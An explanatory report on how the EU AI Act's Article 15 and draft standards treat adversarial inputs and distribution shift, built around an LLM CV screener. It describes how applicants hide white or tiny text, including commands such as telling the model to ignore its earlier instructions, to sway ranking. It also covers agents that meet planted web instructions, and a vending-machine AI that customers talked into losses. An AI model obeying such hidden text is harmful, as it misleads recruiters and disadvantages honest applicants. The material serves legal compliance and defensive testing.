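# Adversarial inputs and distribution shift in high-risk AI systems: what EU law requires and how providers test and document it

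## Two ways a working AI system can fail, and the law that addresses them

Adversarial inputs and distribution shift are two reasons an AI system that did well in testing may do badly in use. An adversarial input is an input designed to make the system err. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it processes afterwards. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 regulation, requires AI systems in certain sensitive uses to stay accurate, robust and secure for as long as they operate. Either problem can cause a system to fall short of that requirement.

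A hiring system can fail in both ways. Suppose an employer uses a large language model (software trained on text to read and write ordinary language) to score each CV against a job description, and recruiters read only the top 50. In tests on two years of past applications, its ranking agreed well with that of experienced recruiters. Then an applicant pastes a list of skills into a CV in white letters on a white page. The recruiter cannot see the list, but the program that extracts text from the file includes it, and the applicant moves into the top 50. Some months later, the employer offers the same job as remote work and receives applications from countries whose degrees and job titles hardly appeared in the test data. The system ranks good candidates too low, although nobody has attacked it or changed the software since it was tested.

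### Manipulated CVs in practice

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to sway automated screening. Applicants can hide text by matching it to the background colour, shrinking it to one point, or placing it beyond the edge of the page. The study's detector searches for text that a machine can extract but a person cannot see, and a language model then classifies the hiding as deliberate or not.

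The 1% is a rough figure. The researchers checked flagged CVs by hand and estimated that about one flag in seven was a false alarm, which would leave about 0.9%. They also checked 100 CVs that two different detectors had passed, found no hidden text, and called the 1% a conservative lower bound. But it is a lower bound only if missed manipulations were at least as common as false alarms, and a sample of 100 is too small to show that.

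More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction to the model. They were lists of skills, invented experience and similar material, and applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before screening by language model was common. Only a small minority tried commands, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Security researchers call both kinds prompt injection, and much of their work concerns the commands. *ResumeShield* (2026), which offers a benchmark for attacks on CV screening, attributes the weakness to the model receiving the candidate's text as an instruction rather than as material to judge. That explanation fits the commands well but fits a hidden list of skills poorly, because the list can work even when the model treats it as material to judge. The problem with such a list is that it may be false and the recruiter who could question it never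 sees it.

Applicants also respond to one another. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments in which they added self-promotional text but no new qualifications to résumés. The text reliably raised a candidate's rank when candidates were of similar quality and few used it. The advantage shrank as more candidates used it and collapsed once its use was widespread. When candidates varied in quality, the text was less effective on average, but it occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

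### What makes an input adversarial

For a system f, an input x and a change d to that input, x + d is adversarial if the size of d is at most some limit e, the correct answer stays the same, and f(x + d) differs from f(x). The usual definition also assumes that f(x) is correct. Without the condition that the correct answer stays the same, the definition could cover a CV to which an applicant has added a newly completed course. That addition may change the score, but the correct answer changes too because the applicant is better qualified.

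The size of a change to an input can be measured in different ways. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any single number in the input (the max norm). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for limits of this kind. Many digital images store each brightness value in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier should not react to differences that the file format discards. For a CV, one might instead count the words added or ask what a reader would notice on the page. By the second measure, white text on a white page is a change of size zero. A claim that a system withstands adversarial inputs therefore means little unless the provider states both the measure and the limit.

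Small changes can have large effects because they add up. Take a system that computes a score from 1,000 inputs by multiplying each by a weight and summing the results, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.02. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so that each change pushes the score the same way:

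- effect of one change: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002
- effect of all 1,000 together: 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2

If the pass mark is 0.5, an applicant who scored 0.35 now scores 0.55 and passes. In general, the score moves by e × m × n, where e is the limit on the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The movement grows with n even when e stays the same, so with 10,000 such inputs the score would move by 2.

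Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked out this arithmetic, also tested it on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they shifted the pixels by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the classifier's weights. That shift is not tiny, but people can still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered in a similar way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

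They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear scores. Later evidence contradicts this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along a straight line. Attack directions crossed many more pieces than random directions did, so the network's behaviour along them is unusually non-linear. The 1,000-input example correctly shows how harmless-looking changes accumulate in a linear score, but it does not explain why a particular deep network fails.

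### What can change between testing and use

Let P_train(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x together with correct answer y in the data behind the system, and P_use(x, y) the same probability in use. Distribution shift means that the two differ. Either one can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of the input given the answer. Researchers name each kind of shift after the part that changes.

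**A change in inputs, P(x).** This is usually called covariate shift. For example, a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face has to process pictures of the owner in a hat and scarf in winter. Such pictures were rare in its training data, but the owner is the same person, so the right answer for any given picture has not changed. The remote applicants are another example, provided that a given CV indicates a candidate's suitability as well as it did before. Covariate shift does damage where the system had too few examples to learn from, and may do none elsewhere.

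**Label shift** is a change in the mix of outcomes, P(y). Suppose a flu test comes out positive for 90% of people who have flu and 10% of people who do not. In January, half the patients at a clinic have flu, and 90% of positive results are correct. By June, only 10% of patients have flu. Among 100 patients, the test now gives 9 correct positives and 9 false ones, so only half of positive results are correct. The symptoms of flu and the test's error rates are the same as in January, but fewer patients have flu. An employer faces label shift when an advertisement on a mass job site brings in many more unqualified applicants.

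**The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), can change.** This is called concept shift or concept drift. For example, a flat that rented for €900 a few years ago may rent for €1,200 today with the same size, street and number of rooms, so a model trained on the old rents now estimates too low. In hiring, concept shift happens when the job changes and the experience that used to mark out a good candidate no longer does. It is the hardest of the three kinds of shift to notice because the CVs may look the same as before. The employer has to find out how well people did the job, which takes months and is possible only for the people it hired.

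Real shifts usually combine more than one category, and the categories overlap even in theory. If the share of a clinic's patients who have flu falls while the symptoms of flu stay the same, the mix of symptoms at the clinic changes too, and so does the chance that a patient with a given cough has flu. The category names are most useful as descriptions of what has stayed fixed, because that determines which repair will work.

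### Why an attack differs from a natural change

Suppose that chance, rather than an attacker, moves each of the linear score's 1,000 inputs up or down by 0.02, independently and with equal probability. Most of the effects cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and a typical change (one standard deviation) is 0.0002 × √1000, or about 0.006. The attacker changes the score by 0.2, roughly 32 times as much, with input changes of the same size. Random changes would match this only if all 1,000 went in the right direction, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^301. Even the probability of reaching half the attacker's effect is less than 1 in 10^54. A tester who tries random variations is therefore extremely unlikely to find a failure that an attacker who knows the weights can calculate in one step.

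Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing. They trained a network on images with added random noise of the same size as the attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network with ordinary training.

Natural changes, however, are seldom random and independent from pixel to pixel. A new scanner may brighten every pixel by 0.02, which changes the score by 0.02 times the sum of the weights. If the positive and negative weights cancel out, the score stays the same. If all the weights have the same sign, the score changes by as much as it would under the best attack. A natural shift can therefore do as much harm as an attack, but only by chance, because no one chose it to exploit the weights.

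This difference affects what a provider can conclude from a test result. Under natural conditions, the provider needs to know the average error over P_use, which a random sample can estimate. If a system errs on 1% of 10,000 sampled cases, it will err on about 1% of future cases as long as the distribution stays the same. Against an attacker, the provider needs to know the worst result over all changes within the limit e, and a random sample gives very little information about that. An attacker needs only one of the inputs in the failing 1% and can submit it repeatedly.

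The CV data also show that the two problems affect each other. In the older of the two hireEZ collections, the share of CVs with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the number of such CVs in the company's matching product kept growing even as their share declined, because applications increased faster. Manipulated CVs are thus part of P_use, and their share changes over time. Baxi and colleagues found that the benefit of manipulation depends on how many applicants attempt it, so a test with one manipulated CV may not predict the result with twenty.

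### The AI Act as product-safety law

The AI Act follows the pattern of the EU's rules for lifts, toys and medical devices. The law sets requirements, the maker shows before sale that the product meets them, and public authorities can intervene afterwards. The Act bans a few practices and imposes transparency duties on some systems, but its heaviest obligations apply to high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

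Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make an AI system high-risk, among them hiring, credit and biometrics. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, and the *Employment* page of the European Commission's help desk for the Act gives an automated tool for matching and ranking candidates as an example. Draft Commission guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, also mention CV screening. Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use poses no significant risk, but the Commission rejects that exemption in a worked example where the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The same reasoning would apply to the CV screener described above.

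An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. For example, software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger qualifies, but software that only shortens the wait for the lift generally does not. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

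Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. If an employer buys a CV screener, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a screener for its own recruiters is both. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight and, in Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

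Before marketing the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets those requirements. The provider of a hiring system carries out this assessment itself. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, are meant to make the task manageable by turning general legal wording into technical steps. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one such standard has been published so far, on quality management.

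For now, providers have to work from texts with different legal weight. The Act is binding. Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but courts may interpret it differently. Following a draft standard gives no presumption of conformity. Research papers have no legal standing, though most methods for testing against adversarial inputs come from them.

### When the rules start to apply

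The high-risk requirements are already law, but providers do not yet have to meet them. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and, as the law firm Cobalt notes, from 2 August 2027 for systems in Annex I products. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced those dates in Article 113 of the Act:

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
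| Uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The text in the Official Journal confirms both new dates, and European Parliament Research still gave them in October. The European Union said it delayed the dates because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The wording of Article 15 did not change. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, part of the nonprofit's online edition of the Act, shows the same text with the new dates.

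If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption gives providers that want to avoid the new requirements some reason not to retrain a model after distribution shift. A CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 stays exempt while its design stays the same, however much the applicants change. Retraining it on the new applicants could end the exemption if the retraining amounts to a significant change of design.

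## Reading the duty in Article 15

The five paragraphs of Article 15 require accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but set no thresholds, so a provider has to work out from the wording how well its system must perform and which threats it must withstand. Recitals 75 to 77, which are among the numbered explanations at the start of the law, help with this. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

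### Consistent performance over the lifecycle

Paragraph 1, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it achieves an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle. A CV screener that ranks candidates well at release does not meet this duty if its design makes it likely to get much worse within months.

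Paragraph 2 places a duty on the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, each provider picks its own accuracy metric and, under paragraph 3, declares it in the instructions for use. That choice can hide a failure. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, that 100 of them are suitable, and that the applicant pool then changes:

| | Suitable candidates accepted | Unsuitable candidates rejected | Accuracy | Share of suitable candidates found |
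|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 of 100 | 860 of 900 | 94% | 80% |
| After the change | 50 of 100 | 880 of 900 | 93% | 50% |

A provider that reports only accuracy will show a loss of one percentage point, even though the system now misses half of the good candidates. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) raises this problem for robustness in general. Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on altered or shifted data, so a system can look more robust under one metric than another.

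The Act does not define "consistent" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency, but variance alone would not be enough, because it shows neither the trend in accuracy nor its level. Monthly accuracy of 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88% has the same variance as 90, 88, 92, 89 and 91%, although the first series declines steadily and the second looks like noise. A system that is right only 60% of the time every month has zero variance.

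"Lifecycle" is undefined too, and Article 12 uses "lifetime" instead. The two words may mean the same thing, or "lifecycle" may also include design and development. The difference is small in practice, because the Act does not apply to development and testing before release unless the provider tests in real-world conditions. The wider meaning is mainly a reason to consider Article 15 while designing the system.

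### Errors in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5

Paragraph 4 concerns things that go wrong without anyone intending it, and paragraph 5 concerns attacks. Their wording differs in other ways as well:

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment | attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |
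| Level | "as resilient as possible" | "resilient", with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | technical and organisational | technical |
| Examples | backup and fail-safe plans | measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws |

Data poisoning means tampering with training data, and model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components used in training. Confidentiality attacks are attempts to extract information about the model or the data used to build it. Paragraph 4 also regulates feedback loops in systems that keep learning while in use.

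Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the errors and faults, and suggests a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. Recital 76 covers attacks by third parties, who are "malicious" rather than "unauthorised" in the wording on ai-act-law.eu's page *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks*, and who may also get in through the ordinary IT infrastructure around the model.

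Nolte and colleagues think "as resilient as possible" asks for more than "resilient". They read the longer phrase as specifying what "appropriate" means for robustness, and suggest that it is stricter because errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control, whereas attackers are not. That reasoning is plausible for a software bug but weak for distribution shift, since a provider has no more control over the labour market than over attackers. The wording can also support the opposite view, because "as resilient as possible" excuses a provider from doing the impossible, while "resilient" alone does not. Since the rest of the Act qualifies both phrases, a provider would be unwise to plan on a large difference between them.

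### What "appropriate" leaves to the provider

Article 8 helps define "appropriate" by requiring providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art when meeting the requirements. Article 9 requires testing against thresholds set in advance and allows some risk to remain, provided that it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level changes with the technology and that providers must reassess it regularly. They also read the word as an admission that complex models cannot resist every attack, because nobody can anticipate all of them and attackers adapt to each defence.

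The phrase "where appropriate" in paragraph 5 qualifies the list of attacks, so a provider can omit measures against an attack that cannot reach its system. A company that trains a model only on records it produced and stored itself has less need for defences against data poisoning. The maker of a CV screener cannot use this reasoning to omit defences against adversarial inputs, because strangers write every document the system processes.

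The provider can also choose how to deal with attacks. Paragraph 5 refers to measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them, and does not require the model to withstand them on its own. For example, if a provider cannot make its language model ignore hidden text, it can compare the extracted text with the visible page and send any mismatch to a recruiter.

Article 11, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. A provider that decides a measure is not appropriate therefore needs to record why, in terms an authority can check.

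### Where the duty on distribution shift comes from

Article 15 mentions adversarial examples but not distribution shift. A duty to deal with shift therefore has to come from more general wording, which appears in three provisions.

The strongest is the requirement in paragraph 1 for consistent performance. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a software company advertises its screener for vacancies anywhere in Europe, ranking remote applicants from other European countries is part of the system's intended purpose. If it ranks them badly,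 it is not performing consistently, whether the cause is a software fault or a change in who applies.

The definition also means that a provider can limit its duty by describing a narrower use. The provider has to use that description everywhere, because a promise in a sales brochure counts as much as a restriction in the instructions. Use outside the description may still be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the provider has to consider in its risk management.

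Paragraph 4 offers a second basis, though it fits distribution shift less closely. It covers errors, faults or inconsistencies in "the environment in which the system operates", but nothing in the environment is faulty when a job attracts a new group of applicants. One can call the mismatch between old data and new applicants an inconsistency, and recital 75's "unexpected situations" supports that reading, but a provider could reasonably dispute it. Nolte and colleagues do place distribution shift under the Act's robustness requirement, giving the example of a hospital whose new X-ray machine produces images in a different format.

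Article 10, on data, covers distribution shift that is already present on the first day of use. Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect, as far as that purpose demands, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. A screener meant for Portuguese hospitals should not rely only on data from German car factories. If a system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to its testing data. A provider that builds a screener on a bought-in language model may argue that this exception applies, but it still needs test data that fit the setting.

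Article 15(1) covers later changes in the setting, which Article 10 does not. It regulates how providers design and develop a system, so it does not require them to guarantee good results under every future change. A fair reading is that they must design for changes they can foresee within the intended purpose and have a way of noticing the others.

### How the Act's terms differ from those of researchers

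In machine learning, "robustness" covers both data that shift or contain noise (non-adversarial robustness) and inputs that someone alters on purpose (adversarial robustness). Nolte and colleagues match non-adversarial robustness to "robustness" in paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness to "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5. A research paper on "robust accuracy", which usually means accuracy under attack, is therefore evidence for the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

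The Act does not follow this division everywhere. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which it builds treated resilience to attack as part of "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's 2021 proposal was the first official text to move attacks to cybersecurity, but recital 27 of the Act still includes resilience to attack in technical robustness.

The division also conflicts with the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. "Cybersecurity" therefore has a wider meaning in the certificate than in Article 15.

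Another mismatch is that researchers mostly study models, while Article 15 applies to whole systems, including databases, sensors, user interfaces and the software that prepares inputs. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component individually and then combine the results. That goes further than the wording of Article 15 and could miss the hidden-text problem. The program that extracts text from a CV works correctly, and the language model processes the text it receives. The failure arises because the recruiter sees a different document from the one the model processes, and only a test of the complete system would reveal it.

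### An applicant who games the system

Errors and attacks are hardest to tell apart when the person causing the problem has permission to submit input. Suppose an employer invites people to upload CVs, and one applicant hides a list of invented skills in the file. Paragraph 5 covers "unauthorised third parties". The applicant is outside the paragraph if "unauthorised" refers to access, because the employer allowed the upload, but inside it if the word refers to the manipulation, because nobody gave permission to influence the ranking with text that recruiters cannot see.

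The word "unauthorised" makes better sense when applied to the manipulation. Attackers often deliver adversarial examples through the ordinary input channel. For example, a traveller wearing patterned glasses designed to fool a face-recognition gate is entitled to stand in front of the camera. If permission to supply an input took a person outside paragraph 5, the paragraph's reference to adversarial examples would cover very little.

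*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how customers manipulated an AI system they were authorised to use, though it was not a high-risk system. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, and employees obtained steep discounts just by asking. When the Wall Street Journal tried a later version in its offices, the system gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000.

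A provider that prefers the narrower reading must still address hidden text, because paragraph 4 covers errors arising from interaction "with natural persons". The classification affects the required level of resilience and whether organisational measures, such as spot checks by recruiters, are compulsory.

Nolte and colleagues propose a test for whether a vulnerability is "AI-specific", another term that the Act leaves undefined. A vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a system of fixed, human-written rules would remove it. Vulnerability to a hidden command is therefore AI-specific, because the command has no effect on a program that only counts keywords. A hidden list of skills would also work on the keyword counter, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific under the test, even though the list is an input designed to cause a mistake, which paragraph 5 expressly mentions.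 The provider should treat both vulnerabilities as covered, because the opening sentence of paragraph 5 applies to all system vulnerabilities.

### An accident that looks like an attack

A CV can contain hidden text without the applicant knowing. If a template has white text on a dark sidebar and a file converter drops the dark colour, the text becomes white on a white page. Detectors for hidden text do wrongly flag some applicants, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that about one flagged CV in seven was a false alarm.

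The same file with hidden text falls under paragraph 4 if the applicant was not trying to alter the output, and under paragraph 5 if they were. The system cannot distinguish the two cases because the inputs are identical. A provider therefore cannot sort its test cases by paragraph from the inputs alone, and will have to use one set of tests on hidden text for both.

Meeting one of the two paragraphs can also make it harder to meet the other. A screener that rejects every CV with hidden text may resist the attack well but also reject honest applicants whose faulty files contain such text. Those rejections are errors under paragraph 4. A provider that reports how many attacks its filter stops should also report how many honest applicants it rejects.

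### An AI agent that reads hostile web text

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited human supervision. A recruiter might use one to look up candidates' personal websites, and one of those sites might contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to recommend the site's owner. Paragraph 5 fits this case well because the owner is a third party, nobody authorised the instruction, and its purpose is to change the agent's output. Nolte and colleagues put jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safety limits, under cybersecurity. The same reasoning applies here, although a jailbreak normally comes from the user, who in this case is the victim.

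If the agent instead opens a security researcher's blog that quotes such an instruction as a warning, and follows it, nobody has attacked the agent. The failure comes from the environment and belongs under paragraph 4. An agent on the open web will encounter both malicious pages and pages that quote malicious instructions, so its provider should test with both.

It can also be difficult to say what counts as a mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy presupposes a clear standard of correctness, which many agents' tasks lack. For instance, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single decision is plainly correct. They find that robustness comes closest to capturing what can go wrong with agents, but is hard to achieve in practice. The lack of a clear standard matters less when testing against hostile text,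 because a tester can run the agent with and without the planted passage and compare what it does, without needing an agreed correct answer.

Article 15 applies to an agent only if the agent is classified as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. Under the draft, a disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses remain feasible and foreseeable.

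Nolte and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, have a cybersecurity duty but no explicit robustness duty. A provider that builds an agent or screener on someone else's model therefore cannot assume that the law has made its supplier test for distribution shift. However, Article 25(4) requires the provider and supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply.

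### What the Cyber Resilience Act can cover

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, another 2024 regulation, sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which include software. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 on three conditions:

- The product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of that law's Annex I.
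- The manufacturer's processes, including its handling of vulnerabilities, meet those in Part II.
- The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Under the last condition, a provider taking this route still has to work out what Article 15 requires against adversarial inputs and show that the system achieves it. The Cyber Resilience Act calls for secure default settings and free security updates, but these do not stop a screener from following a hidden command. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* page confirms that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

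The route does not cover accuracy or robustness, which Article 12 expressly leaves to the AI Act. Providers therefore need other evidence on distribution shift. They also need it for accidental hidden text and, if a court were to place that case under paragraph 4, for the applicant who games the system.

Some providers cannot use the route. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products that a manufacturer supplies on the market, so an employer that builds a screener only for its own recruiters is unlikely to qualify. A screener offered purely as a web service may also fall outside the Act's scope. The law firm Hannes Snellman gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which Article 12 applies, so the route would be unavailable for the first nine days after the high-risk rules start for Annex III systems.

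The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements as well. The exception is for certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical. If the AI Act would let providers assess these products themselves, they must instead use the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures for the cybersecurity part.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments left Article 15 unchanged, along with the passages of Article 10 on representative data and the setting of use. The changes to Article 10 concern the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, which now has its own article, 4a. A new Article 42(3) repeats the Cyber Resilience Act's rule in the AI Act. According to the EU's recital, this is meant to make the rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact.

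Article 15 may no longer apply in full to some Annex I products. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where another product law, such as the one on medical devices, already gives equivalent or higher protection. For a maker of medical AI, a comparable requirement in that law may therefore replace part of Article 15. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and the limits may not reduce the overall level of protection. The change does not affect hiring systems or other Annex III uses.

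The amendments took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The equivalent rules for machinery, due by 2 August 2028, must reflect Article 15 and ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act. Until the machinery regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on standards under the Act.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI emergency brake never engages because the system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind a stack of boxes. They argue that standards cannot fill the gap because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

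They are right about standards, but there may never be a gap. The high-risk rules for other Annex I products also start on 2 August 2028, so if the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will have equivalent duties on the same day. Until then, machinery makers have to meet the machinery regulation's existing requirements for safe and reliable control systems. The main risk is that the Commission is late or that its version of Article 15 is weaker. The forklift's failure is an ordinary error with no attacker involved, so the wording that matters most for it is whatever replaces "as resilient as possible" and "consistently" in the new requirements.

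## Using the draft standards and official guidance

Most of the harmonised standards that should explain what Article 15 means by "appropriate" and "consistently" do not exist yet. As of early December 2026, the only standard with legal effect under the AI Act concerns quality management. A draft standard on cybersecurity, which covers adversarial inputs, came out in May 2026. The robustness standard, which would cover most of distribution shift, became a separate project in August and has no public draft.

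### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to draft the standards. Both are private organisations, and their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. The Commission says its request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate items in the request, although Article 15 of the Act covers all three, so a provider may gain a presumption of conformity for one of them well before another.

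A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National members comment and vote on each draft in an enquiry, and normally vote again in a second ballot, the Formal Vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. Under the 2025 version of its request, the Commission may cite a standard in part, and the presumption then covers only that part.

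One standard, EN 18286, has completed this path. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026), and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard covers how an organisation that provides AI systems defines, implements and maintains a quality management system. Article 17 of the Act requires such a system to include procedures for testing and validation. But a company can follow sound procedures and still sell a CV screener that ranks applicants badly once hidden text or a new applicant pool appears, and EN 18286 gives no presumption that the screener itself meets Article 15.

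A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not replace EN 18286. The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 differ from the Act's.

### A faster route for late standards

CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025 because the standards were running late. They set the last quarter of 2026 as the target and asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the enquiry on a draft is positive, the draft skips the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 addresses the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

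This makes a draft at the enquiry stage more useful than usual, because the published text may be close to it. It also means the first published version of a standard may contain mistakes that someone has already pointed out, so a provider that finds a weak requirement in a draft should not assume that publication will correct it.

The way the standards are made has also drawn criticism. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November to make the process more transparent. The inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation.

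### The draft cybersecurity standard in order

The draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The "pr" marks it as a draft, and CEN-CENELEC warns readers on the cover not to refer to it as a European Standard. CEN-CENELEC submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026 and planned to publish the final standard on 12 January 2027, just after the target. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards body. No result of the enquiry appears to be public.

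Anyone can read the draft's contents list, introduction, scope and opening definitions for free. DIN lists the full draft from €149.80. The free part shows the headings and the order of the work but not the detailed requirements, so a provider that wants to base its tests on the draft will have to buy it.

The draft sets out a general framework in clause 5, then covers analysis, measures, tests and records in that order. The right-hand column below shows how the provider of a CV screener might fill in each step. These examples are not from the draft.

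| Clause | Subject | Possible entry for a CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances | Anyone can upload a file. The recruiter sees the page, while the model receives the extracted text. |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | The extraction program keeps text that is invisible on the page. |
| 8 | Threats | An applicant hides invented skills or a command in order to reach the top 50. |
| 9 | Risks | If 1% of CVs contain hidden text, 10,000 applications include about 100 of them. Honest applicants may lose interviews. |
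| 10 | Measures | Software compares the extracted text with the visible page and sends mismatches to a recruiter. |
| 11 | Testing | Testers add hidden text to CVs whose rank they know and count how many enter the top 50. |
| 12 | Documentation | The file holds all of the above, the test results and a warning for the instructions for use. |

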